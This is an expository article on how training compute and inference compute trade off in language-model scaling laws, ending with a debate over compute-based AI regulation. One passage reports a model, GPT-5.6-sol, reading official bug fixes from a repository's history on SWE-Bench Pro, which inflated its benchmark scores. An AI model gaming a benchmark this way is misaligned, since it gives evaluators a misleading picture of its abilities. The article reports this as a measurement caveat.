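The extra term again favours a smaller model, this time because it gets more attempts at each question. In the lifetime-cost law, its advantage is the compute it saves on every token users request.

Under this condition, if only the training budget grows, the data term shrinks towards zero and the best N approaches a constant. Nearly all of the additional training compute then goes into data, so the recommended number of tokens per parameter grows without limit. If only the inference budget grows, the sampling term shrinks and the best model moves back towards the Chinchilla size. However, Roberts and colleagues found that their recommendations changed little across the inference budgets they tried.

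### From average accuracy to coverage

The second law predicts coverage directly. Calculating coverage from an average accuracy p as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives too high a result whenever questions differ in difficulty. That p could be obtained by predicting the loss from N and D and converting it to accuracy with a sigmoid, as Meta did for Llama 3.

If a model answers one question correctly half the time and never answers a second correctly, its average accuracy is 25%. With p = 0.25 and k = 10, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ predicts 94% coverage after ten samples. The true figure is 50%, because extra samples cannot help with the second question and most are unnecessary for the first. The formula is concave in p, so its value at the average p is at least as high as the average of its values across questions.

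Roberts and colleagues avoid this by predicting a whole distribution of success rates, in three steps:

1. The Chinchilla formula gives a predicted loss L from N and D.
2. A sigmoid turns L into the average success rate μ, and an exponential function turns it into a concentration ν, which is high when the questions are similar in difficulty.
3. The success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a = μν and b = (1 − μ)ν.

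Averaging coverage over that distribution gives

pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a standard integral that a computer can evaluate directly. The effect of ν is large. If the average success rate is 10% in every case, the formula gives:

| Concentration ν | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (all questions equally hard) | 10% | 65% | 100% |
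| 10 | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 41% |

Since ν depends on the loss, training can change how much a model gains from sampling as well as its starting accuracy.

### Results from small models

Roberts and colleagues fitted both laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens. The training budgets ranged from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They used eight tasks. Four were existing benchmarks, including LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The other four were sets of simple questions that they generated with other language models.

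To test extrapolation, they fitted the laws to 85 models from an existing collection and predicted the results of 21 overtrained models that they trained themselves. The average error was 2.8% for the first law and 8.4% for the second, and both laws predicted somewhat better results than the overtrained models achieved. A Chinchilla formula fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters can be expected to err in this direction.

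The two percentages are hard to compare, because one law predicts −log(pass@k) and the other predicts pass@k. A small error in the logarithm can mean a large error in coverage. For example, if coverage is 0.14%, its negative logarithm is 6.6, and a 2.8% error in that number changes coverage by about a fifth.

They also compared the best overtrained model with the best Chinchilla-style model at equal budgets of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token for inference. The sample counts below follow from k = budget/(2N).

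| Task | Best overtrained model | Coverage | Chinchilla-optimal model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37M, 27 samples | 49.9% | 455M, 2.2 samples | 27.3% |
| Simple reasoning | 37M, 27 samples | 57.9% | 901M, 1.1 samples | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 84M, 12 samples | 14.6% | 901M, 1.1 samples | 5.8% |
| Commonsense causes | 37M, 27 samples | 8.1% | 901M, 1.1 samples | 1.4% |
| Spatial reasoning | 37M, 27 samples | 6.0% | 901M, 1.1 samples | 1.1% |
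| OpenBookQA | 37M, 27 samples | 1.4% | 901M, 1.1 samples | 0.3% |
| SciQ | 37M, 27 samples | 1.2% | 611M, 1.6 samples | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy | 149M, 6.7 samples | 0.14% | 611M, 1.6 samples | 0.07% |

The overtrained model did better on every task. At this training budget, the 6ND approximation implies about 3,100 training tokens per parameter for the 37-million-parameter model, more than 150 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20. On five tasks, the comparison model has 901 million parameters and only about five tokens per parameter, well below that ratio. The inference budget covers barely one sample from a model of that size, so these rows mostly compare 27 attempts by the small model with one by the large model.

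The small model's extra attempts can account for its whole advantage. On OpenBookQA, its coverage of 1.4% over 27 samples corresponds to a success rate of about 0.05% per sample, if every question's success rate is low. The large model's rate is about 0.27% per sample, five times as high.

Roberts and colleagues calculated coverage without drawing samples. They used the probability that each model assigned to the exact text of the correct answer as its success rate. Scores on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and SciQ, which are normally multiple-choice benchmarks, are tiny because a model got credit only for the probability of producing the reference wording, not for other ways of expressing the right answer.

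These scores also measure coverage rather than accuracy. On LAMBADA, identifying the correct last word among 27 guesses requires the answer key, so the smaller model might lose its lead if the system had to return a single answer.

Overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on the three tasks that had training sets. On SciQ, with a supporting passage in the prompt, an overtrained 84-million-parameter model fine-tuned on the answers alone reached 66.8% coverage, compared with 57.6% for a Chinchilla-optimal model with 347 million parameters. The recommended amount of overtraining was somewhat lower than before fine-tuning, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. None of these models was trained to reason through reinforcement learning.

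The recommendations for larger models are extrapolations. Roberts and colleagues plotted them up to 10²⁵ FLOP of training, about 390,000 times the largest training budget in their data.

### Does training add to sampling or multiply it?

In the first Train-to-Test law, training and sampling are in separate terms, so raising k reduces −log(pass@k) by the same amount for every model. If G is 2, even unlimited samples can multiply single-sample coverage by at most e², or 7.4. A model with a 1% success rate on every question would then level off at 7.4% coverage, although its true coverage would pass 95% by 300 samples. Under this law, no model could exceed 13.5% accuracy on one sample either, because the other terms cannot be negative.

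As k grows, coverage approaches 100% under the second law, but the first law keeps a floor of E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ. The floor would be realistic only if some questions were unsolvable without more training.

The additive form causes less error when models are weak and samples are few. When every success rate is far below 1/k, drawing k samples multiplies coverage by about k, whatever the model. Many of the scores in the table are in this range, which may help explain why such a simple formula fitted them. At the inference budget used in the table, even the 5-million-parameter model gets only 200 samples, so a good fit is weak evidence that the formula holds for thousands of samples.

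The additive form also conflicts with the sideways shift that Brown and colleagues found within model families, which corresponds to

−log(coverage) ≈ a × (m × k)⁻ᵇ

where m is the factor by which training raises success rates. Training and sampling now multiply each other, so a cut in training always requires the same proportional increase in samples. In the additive law, the required increase grows as the target rises and becomes infinite at the weaker model's floor.

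The most direct test comes from Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used the eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at up to eight points during each model's training. This gave them models across about five orders of magnitude of training compute C. For 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, they fitted

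−log(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k)/C^α(k)

separately for each k. If the additive law were right, only the floor E₀ would change with k, while C₀ and α would stay the same. All three changed:

| Benchmark and samples | Floor E₀ | Exponent α | Fall in the compute term per tenfold increase in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1 sample | about 2 | 0.12 | 24% |
| GSM8K, 10,000 samples | about 0 | 0.38 | 58% |
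| MATH, 10,000 samples | about 0.45 | 0.58 | 74% |

On GSM8K, the floor had almost vanished by 100 samples. With more samples, additional training removed a larger fraction of the remaining shortfall. The coefficient C₀ rose by about four orders of magnitude, but it is the value of the compute term at a single FLOP, far outside the data, so it has to rise when the curve gets steeper.

The fitted floors describe models like Pythia trained on the same data, not language models in general. A floor of 2 on GSM8K implies that single-sample accuracy can never exceed 13.5%, but newer models score far above that. The MATH floor implies a coverage limit of 64% at 10,000 samples, again only for this family.

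A purely additive law does not fit these Pythia results, but there is no complete replacement for it here. Schaeffer and colleagues fit separate coefficients for each k and give no equation for how the coefficients change with k, so their law describes performance as a function of training compute only at each fitted k.

They also tested how far such slices extrapolate by predicting the largest Pythia model's results from those of smaller models. With one or 100 samples, predictions became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 samples, the fit needed models with at least about a thirtieth. By that standard, the extrapolation of the Train-to-Test laws to 10²⁵ FLOP goes several thousand times too far.

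Separating training compute into parameters and data improved the fit within the observed range but did not clearly improve the forecast for the largest model. A third formula used the probability that a model assigns to a benchmark's own worked solutions. Its coefficients stabilized at much lower training compute than those of the other formulas, about 100,000 times less than the target model's, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall.

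Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a more flexible formula that allows both kinds of interaction. In its simplest form, with training compute x₁ and inference compute x₂ as inputs, it reduces to

error = a + b × x₁^(−c₁) × x₂^(−c₂) + b₁ × x₁^(−d₁) + b₂ × x₂^(−d₂)

In the product term, one kind of compute can replace the other at a constant rate. Each of the last two terms is a limit that only more of one particular input can remove. The full version allows the slopes to change at several points and can describe error that rises again after falling.

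The formula extrapolated better than simpler ones on eight of nine language tasks, but those tasks varied only training. Its one test on inference used Sadhukhan and colleagues' measurements of error on the 2024 AIME at different chain-of-thought lengths. The formula matched the held-out points, but this is a single dataset and the formula has many adjustable constants. Caballero and colleagues also found that a forecast past a bend in the curve works only if the fitted data come close enough to the bend, so even a very flexible law cannot be used to predict a distant plateau.

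### Models that loop through their own layers

Looped models use extra inference compute without generating extra text. They pass each token through some of their layers repeatedly, instead of once as in an ordinary model, so the same trained model can use different amounts of computation per token.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trained looped models with 140 million and 370 million parameters and fitted one law to both training and inference. During training, the number of loops varied randomly around an average μ. At inference, the user chooses the number of loops T. The predicted loss is

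L = E + X/N(μ)ˣ + Y/Dʸ + Z × exp(−z × T/μ)

N(μ) is the number of parameters the model would have if every loop used its own copy of the layers. The first three terms come from training and set a floor on the loss. The last term is the added loss from using too few loops, and it shrinks by the same factor with every additional μ loops.

Training therefore limits what inference compute can achieve, and a developer who wants to benefit from many more loops has to train with more of them. At every size tested, up to 1.3 billion parameters, the gains had nearly stopped by the point where the number of loops at inference (T) equaled the average number in training (μ). A 140-million-parameter model trained with an average of eight loops scored 7.5 on a collection of language tasks when it used one loop at inference, 13.5 with four and 14.0 with eight.

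Because the last term depends on T/μ, a model trained with more loops needs more loops at inference to approach its floor. With a small inference budget, a model trained with few loops can do better than one trained with many, and the order can reverse as the budget grows. A law that adds separate terms for training and inference cannot produce this reversal.

On models left out of the fit, the law predicted the loss with an average error of 0.85% to 1.31%. When Prairie and colleagues used the measured loss at T = μ instead of a predicted floor, the error fell to 0.10% to 0.17%, so most of the uncertainty was in the training part of the law. The law predicts loss rather than accuracy, and they tested it only on models much smaller than current commercial ones.

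The second law for looped models measures how much a loop is worth in parameters. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fitted

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ × N_rec)ᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where r is the number of passes through the looped layers, N_rec is the number of parameters in those layers and N_once is the number in the rest. If φ were 1, four passes would be as good as four separate sets of layers. If φ were 0, the extra passes would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so four passes are worth about 1.9 sets of layers.

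In their example, a 410-million-parameter model with four passes performs as well as an ordinary 580-million-parameter model, but it takes as much training compute as a 1-billion-parameter model and about as much inference compute per token. Looping reduces the memory needed for the parameters, but here it uses more training and inference compute than the ordinary model with equal performance. The law covers models that keep the same r in training and use, whereas Parcae's formula lets the user change the number of loops after training.

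### A theory of reasoning step by step

Except in a single test by Caballero and colleagues, none of these formulas takes the length of a chain of thought as its inference budget. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) model answering a question as finding a path through a network of skills, and from this they derive formulas for chains of thought, tree search, best-of-N selection and majority voting.

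*Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses their formula for a chain of thought. A task requires m skills in sequence, and each attempt to apply one takes ω tokens and succeeds with probability p. A chain of Ω tokens has room for n = Ω/ω attempts, so

accuracy = probability of at least m successes in n attempts

Training compute enters through p, which is a sigmoid function of the pretraining loss. The theory therefore predicts accuracy from both budgets. For a task that needs five skills:

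| Attempts that fit in the chain | Accuracy if p = 50% | Accuracy if p = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 62% | 8% |
| 20 | 99% | 59% |
| 40 | 100% | 98% |

The weaker model needs about twice as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. When p is small, accuracy depends almost entirely on the product n × p, so training that doubles p halves the reasoning required. When p is already close to 100%, further training saves almost no reasoning, because the model still has to apply all five skills. The amount of inference compute that additional training can replace therefore varies across the surface.

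Each column is an S-curve whose middle is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues show that their theory reproduces the log-linear growth of accuracy seen in experiments and how the best inference method changes with difficulty. The theory offers one explanation for log-linear growth, but a spread of question difficulties can also produce it without any sequence of skills.

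The chain-of-thought formula also cannot describe the tasks on which Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models less accurate. In the formula, a failed attempt uses up tokens but does no other damage, so accuracy can only rise with length. An extension would need to include some chance that a mistake goes unnoticed and spoils the later steps.

### Measurements on reasoning models

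Recent measurements match only part of this theory. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models did four simple tasks of adjustable size n, such as adding n numbers or checking whether n brackets match, with 100 random problems at each size.

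For each model, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problem grew:

p(n) = p_∞ + (p₀ − p_∞) × exp(−n/ν)

Here p₀ and p_∞ are the success rates for the smallest and largest problems. The constant ν (unrelated to the ν in the beta distribution) measures how large a problem the model can handle. For addition, ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. It grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling the parameters made it about 1.6 times as large. If p₀ is 100% and p_∞ is zero, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest about 76%.

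The number of tokens in correct answers grew as a power of n but did not change systematically with model size. The skill theory instead predicts that a better model needs fewer attempts and so fewer tokens. All five models learned from R1's chains of thought and may have copied their length, which could explain the discrepancy. Another possible explanation is that the problems a small model solves are mostly those on which it makes few mistakes.

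If token counts are the same, the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 47 times as much compute as the 1.5-billion one for each correct answer to a problem of a given size, but it can solve much larger problems. The experiment did not control reasoning length, so it cannot show how much extra tokens would have helped the small models. It also did not measure training compute, and the largest model comes from a different base family than the other four.

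Inference compute can also be used to process a longer prompt instead of generating more tokens. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts accuracy from training compute and prompt length, using 12 versions of Llama 2 on arithmetic, commonsense and translation tasks. The first few worked examples in a prompt helped a lot, and later ones added little. The law covers both budgets, but a longer prompt gives the model more information as well as more computation, so the law's trade-off between training and inference compute does not carry over to longer reasoning.

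Reasoning models add a further input, the compute used for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* approximates the early part of the reinforcement learning S-curve with a straight line:

accuracy ≈ R + S × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

R is the accuracy at the reference amount of reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss predicts it well. S is the gain from each tenfold increase in that amount, which the study relates to the number of pretraining tokens. The formula connects pretraining and reinforcement learning but has no term for the length of the finished model's reasoning.

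None of these laws includes all three of pretraining compute, reinforcement learning compute and reasoning length. With five pretrained models, a researcher could save five checkpoints from each model's reinforcement learning run and test every checkpoint at five reasoning lengths, which would give 125 data points from five runs. The fit would have to allow for an interaction that the additive law omits, because reinforcement learning changes how much a model gains from each additional token.

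## Released models compared by training compute and tokens used

Training a set of models just to vary both training and inference compute is expensive, but developers have already released many models with very different amounts of training. Testing companies publish these models' scores and the number of tokens they used. A researcher can group the models by estimated training compute, plot score against tokens for each group, and see how many tokens each group needs to reach the same score. This gives rough iso-accuracy curves without any new training. However, released models also differ in many other ways, which makes the comparison less clean.

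### An exchange rate from public data

In August 2026, MIRI published an analysis of this kind by Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in its technical governance programme. MIRI is a research institute that advocates an international halt to superintelligence development. The analysis took its scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis and most of its training compute figures from Epoch AI. Its main charts cover GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents.

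Ruiloba Portilla divided the models' token counts into eight bands, equally wide on a logarithmic scale, and averaged the ten highest scores in each band. Repeating this for separate ranges of training compute gave one curve per range. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, and the gains shrank as tokens increased. When the models were grouped by half-year of release instead, newer models also scored higher for the same number of tokens, and the curve for every period flattened. The slopes showed no consistent trend over time.

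Another chart places the models on a grid of training compute and tokens. Each cell shows the average of its top five scores, and cells with similar scores form rough L shapes. Near the corner of the L, more training compute can replace some of the tokens, and vice versa, but along the arms, adding more of one barely reduces how much of the other a model needs. On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same score.

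The plateaus do not show that any single model has stopped improving, because each curve connects different models. The highest token band may contain models that write a lot without being especially good. Scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME also have to flatten as they approach 100%.

Tests that follow individual models give more mixed results. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on a set of 71 cyber tasks were still improving at the largest budget, as on TerminalBench. When models do level off, they can do so for opposite reasons. On the simulated cyberattack The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off apparently because it could not get further, while the newer Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

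### Checking the headline figure

The main estimate of the exchange rate between training and inference compute is based on the tokens needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. The difference is a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, although Ruiloba Portilla reports it as 1.4 orders, which would be a factor of 25. The corrected figure is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute.

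The training compute figures are less exact than the token counts. Each training band is half an order of magnitude wide, so models from two bands nominally ten times apart could differ by anything from 3.2 to 32 times. If 14 times as many tokens made up for a 32-fold difference, each tenfold cut in training compute would require 6 times as many tokens. If they made up for only a 3.2-fold difference, each tenfold cut would require about 200 times as many. The average difference is probably closer to the middle of the 3.2-to-32 range, but the chart does not establish this.

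The token counts are totals for the whole benchmark. If each model answered the 198 questions once, the models with more training used about 560 tokens per question and those with less used about 8,100. Repeated runs would lower both figures without changing their ratio. An answer of 560 tokens is typical of an ordinary model, while 8,100 suggests a long chain of thought, so the comparison may be between large models that do not reason at length and smaller ones trained to do so. In that case, part of the effect that the analysis attributes to tokens comes from the small models' reinforcement learning.

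Token counts also don't measure compute directly, because compute per token depends on the number of active parameters. If parameters grow as the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla rule prescribes, a model with ten times the training compute uses 3.2 times as much compute per token. The smaller model would then use only about 4.5 times as many FLOP for 14 times as many tokens. If both groups had the same number of active parameters, the factor would stay at 14. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, model size relative to the Chinchilla optimum has fallen by about 42% a year, which suggests that the square-root assumption is becoming less accurate.

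### Counting FLOP instead of tokens

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) estimated the FLOP per question, including attention, for 19 open models on five benchmarks. Accuracy levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question on GSM8K and MATH-500, and at higher compute on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Mixture-of-experts models usually had the highest accuracy for their compute.

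Some small models matched ones with more than 30 billion parameters while using less compute. Prucs and colleagues interpret this as inference compute replacing model size, but their scores suggest that training methods also matter a lot. On AIME 2025, the reasoning version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 76.7%, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 26.7%. The ordinary chat version of the small Qwen model also scored well above Gemma, at 50.0%. The study did not compare training compute, so its results cannot show how much inference compute would replace a given amount of training compute.

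It also found that 97% of the models used more compute on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, found the same pattern in two OpenAI models. This can distort any comparison between strong and weak models. A weak model gets more questions wrong and uses more tokens on them, so its average token count rises even if the extra tokens don't improve its score. Its point on the chart moves to the right, making it look as if the model needed those tokens to reach its score.

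Scores for the same model can also differ widely between testers. OpenAI reported 72.1% on AIME 2025 for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort, while Prucs and colleagues measured 56.6%. They sampled only one answer for each of the exam's 30 problems, so chance may explain part of the gap.

### Closely related models

Comparing closely related models removes many of these differences. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together in August 2025, with similar designs and the same kind of post-training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train and the smaller one almost ten times less. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the smaller model used nine times less compute.

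The larger model uses 5.1 billion parameters per token and the smaller one 3.6 billion, so the larger model's compute per token is only 1.4 times as high. Token counts therefore approximate FLOP much better here than in a mixed group of models. By the 6ND formula, the larger model must also have trained on about six times as many tokens, so the two models' training differs in more than model size.

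Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each model gained from extra tokens. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as steeply as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests how well a model handles customer requests using software tools, the smaller model's score rose more steeply. According to a caption, the lines cover three effort levels, but the calculation used only low and high, so each slope rests on two points. The ratio also doesn't show how large the gains were, since gains of 10 points against 2 and 1 point against 0.2 would both give a ratio of 5.

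OpenAI's published scores show more directly where higher effort can make up for less training:

| Benchmark | 20b, low effort | 20b, high effort | 120b, low effort | 120b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 91.7% | 50.4% | 92.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 37.4% | 60.7% | 47.9% | 62.4% |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service) | 35.0% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 67.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8% | 71.5% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
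| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2% | 10.9% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| MMLU | 80.4% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| HealthBench | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 57.6 |

On the first five benchmarks, the smaller model at high effort beat the larger one at low effort, so extra tokens could replace at least some of the training. On HealthBench, the smaller model's best score was 10.5 points below the larger model's worst, so OpenAI's tests don't show how many extra tokens, if any, would let it match the larger model. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on questions that depend on knowledge to its size.

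The gain from the extra training also depended on effort. On AIME 2025, the extra training added 13.3 points at low effort and 0.8 at high effort, where both models were above 90%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 1.0 point at low effort and 4.0 at high effort. On GPQA Diamond, the 10.3-point gain at low effort works out to 10.8 points per tenfold increase in training compute, close to the 12 points in Epoch AI's trend.

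Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models gain more from extra tokens on harder benchmarks. Much of this pattern could come from the S-shape of accuracy curves alone, which flatten near the floor and ceiling, because the larger model is further from the floor on a hard test and closer to the ceiling on an easy one. On Humanity's Last Exam, high effort added 45% more points for the larger model than for the smaller one. The larger model's gain was only 13% larger when measured by the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which allows for the floor at 0% and the ceiling at 100%.

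Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The total improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was equivalent to about ten times more pretraining compute, though estimates for individual benchmarks and settings ranged from 1 to 100 times. Reasoning training and longer thinking each contributed the equivalent of roughly three times more compute, about half the total on a logarithmic scale.

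Switching on extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. If that helped as much as roughly tripling pretraining compute, making up for a tenfold cut in pretraining compute would take about 100 to 400 times as many tokens, far more than the 14 times implied by the GPQA Diamond chart. Epoch calls its estimates highly uncertain, but it makes sense that they imply a larger increase, because Epoch separates the effect of longer thinking from that of reasoning training, while the GPQA Diamond chart attributes both effects to tokens.

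At higher effort settings, a model can look up answers more often as well as reason for longer. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models at each of their effort settings. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol could find a bug's official fix in the project's stored history, and it read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of the apparent gain from inference compute on the original benchmark therefore came from looking up fixes.

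Sun and colleagues also found that a model can fail questions it solved at lower effort even when its average score rises. On GPQA Diamond, the model Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but it failed five it had solved at low. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. The agent tests used one run per task, and in a repeated experiment such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, so the reversals do not prove that more effort made those tasks harder.

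### What the comparison cannot separate

Developers rarely disclose the training compute of closed models, so Epoch AI estimates some of it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks, which include GPQA. A chart of GPQA Diamond scores by training compute is therefore partly circular, because a model's high score can be the reason it was placed in a high compute band.

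In tests on models with known training compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of a factor of 1.8 would be enough to put a model from the middle of one of Ruiloba Portilla's bands in the wrong band. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, because their scores also depend on inference compute. The training figures are therefore most uncertain for many of the models that use the most tokens.

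Newer models get more capability from the same training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, seven months of progress is worth a tenfold increase in training compute. If the models in the lower band are newer on average, part of the apparent effect of using more tokens comes from better methods. The 60-fold estimate counts only training compute, so longer answers may account for some of that progress.

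Token use can rise over time because models use more compute on the same task or because they take on larger tasks. Greenblatt (2026) draws this distinction in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A fixed benchmark holds the tasks constant, but comparisons between benchmarks, or between kinds of everyday use, can mix the two causes.

The average score of a band's ten best models depends on how many models the band contains. If scores in every band follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-ten average is the average of the whole band when it has ten models, and about 17 points higher when it has 100. A crowded band can therefore appear to have a large advantage when its models are no better on average. Ruiloba Portilla names the scarcity of data as the analysis's main limitation, and splitting the data by training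 compute, tokens and release date leaves few models in many groups.

The training figures for distilled models leave out the compute of the larger model they learned from, which makes inference look like a better substitute for training than it is. The problem can also affect base models. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an earlier version of R1, so comparing V3 with R1 doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning training.

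### The dispute over training-compute thresholds

The exchange rate matters for AI regulation because some rules depend on training compute. The EU AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. MIRI's proposed international agreement would require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP. It would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ and post-training runs above 10²³.

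Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that inference scaling could undermine regulation based on training-compute thresholds. The essay's rule of thumb is that each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of pretraining compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference compute would then perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP. Its training compute would be below both the EU and California thresholds, but it would be as capable as models above them.

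Ruiloba Portilla argues that inference scaling weakens the thresholds but does not make them useless. Returns to extra tokens diminish in every period studied, and models with more training remain ahead at any token budget. The most capable systems therefore still need a lot of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla nevertheless advises regulators to allow for the improvement that inference can add when they set a threshold.

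Ord and Ruiloba Portilla hardly differ on the exchange rate. Ord's figure of 0.7 implies 1.43 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of training compute, and Ruiloba Portilla reported 1.4. The corrected figure of 1.16 is slightly more favourable to Ord, since at that rate 10,000 times more tokens would be worth 3.4 orders of training compute. The two disagree about how far the exchange can continue. The GPQA Diamond comparison covers only a 14-fold difference in tokens, so it provides little evidence about a 10,000-fold increase in one model's inference.

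Ord accepts that many current methods reach a plateau, but expects developers to keep raising it. As evidence, Ord cites a chart in which o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But these are different models, so the chart cannot show that o1-mini would have reached o3's performance with the same compute.

The answer also depends on what a threshold is for. If regulators want to identify the most capable models, it helps that more training still gives higher scores at every token budget. If they want to catch every model that could do a particular dangerous task, they need to know whether a model below the threshold can do that task at all. Ord points out that someone who needs only a few answers could use 100,000 times the normal inference compute on them. Ruiloba Portilla does not test this case and leaves repeated sampling to future work.

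Better training methods may weaken a fixed threshold even faster than inference scaling does. If MIRI's 60-fold estimate is right, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute today would take 10²⁴ about seven months from now, with no deliberate increase in inference compute.

By October 2025, Ord had softened the argument, writing in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds but does not necessarily mean that regulators should abandon them. One option is a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference compute, though Ord acknowledges that this would make the rules more complex and the dividing line less clear. Another is to test what models can do with large inference budgets. The EU could adopt capability-based criteria under its existing law, but California could not under SB 53. The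 EU's code of practice already asks developers to account for inference compute when they assess a model's risks.

Developers can also use inference compute in training by letting a model reason at length, training a new model to give the same answers with less reasoning, and repeating the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved at the board game Go in this way. Its final network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, its rating was 3,055, which is still a professional level. Ord is unsure whether repeated rounds would work as well for language models.

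Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop exist, because developers are training smaller models on more data and inference is getting cheaper, but no one can tell from public data whether any developer is using one. Ord notes that the compute used in this process would count toward the EU threshold. But the EU's requirements apply only once a developer puts the model on the European market, so a company could go through many rounds internally before then.

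## Charts of score against cost per task

Many developers keep their models' size and training compute secret, but anyone who sells access to a model has to publish a price. Testing organisations therefore often plot benchmark scores against cost per task, the average dollar cost of running a model on one benchmark item. Each point is one model at one setting, and a line often joins the points for the same model at different effort settings. The cost axis is usually logarithmic. The lines typically flatten as reasoning time increases, according to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a family of puzzle benchmarks.

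Each line is roughly a slice of the accuracy surface along the inference axis, with inference measured in dollars instead of FLOP. The lines represent models that differ in training, size and price per token.

### What cost per task contains

Developers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, and its reasoning counts as writing. Text that the model has already read, and that the server keeps in a cache, usually costs much less. For a model that makes several attempts at each task,

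cost per task = attempts × (new input × input price + cached input × cache price + output × output price)

Some tools, such as web search, add their own charges. The formula shows how a model with cheaper tokens can cost more to use. In this made-up example, the cost of input is small enough to ignore:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Output tokens per answer | 20,000 | 150,000 |
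| Cost of one answer | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Cost of a vote among five answers | $1.00 | $1.50 |

Model B's tokens cost a fifth as much, but it writes 7.5 times as many of them, so each task costs 50% more.

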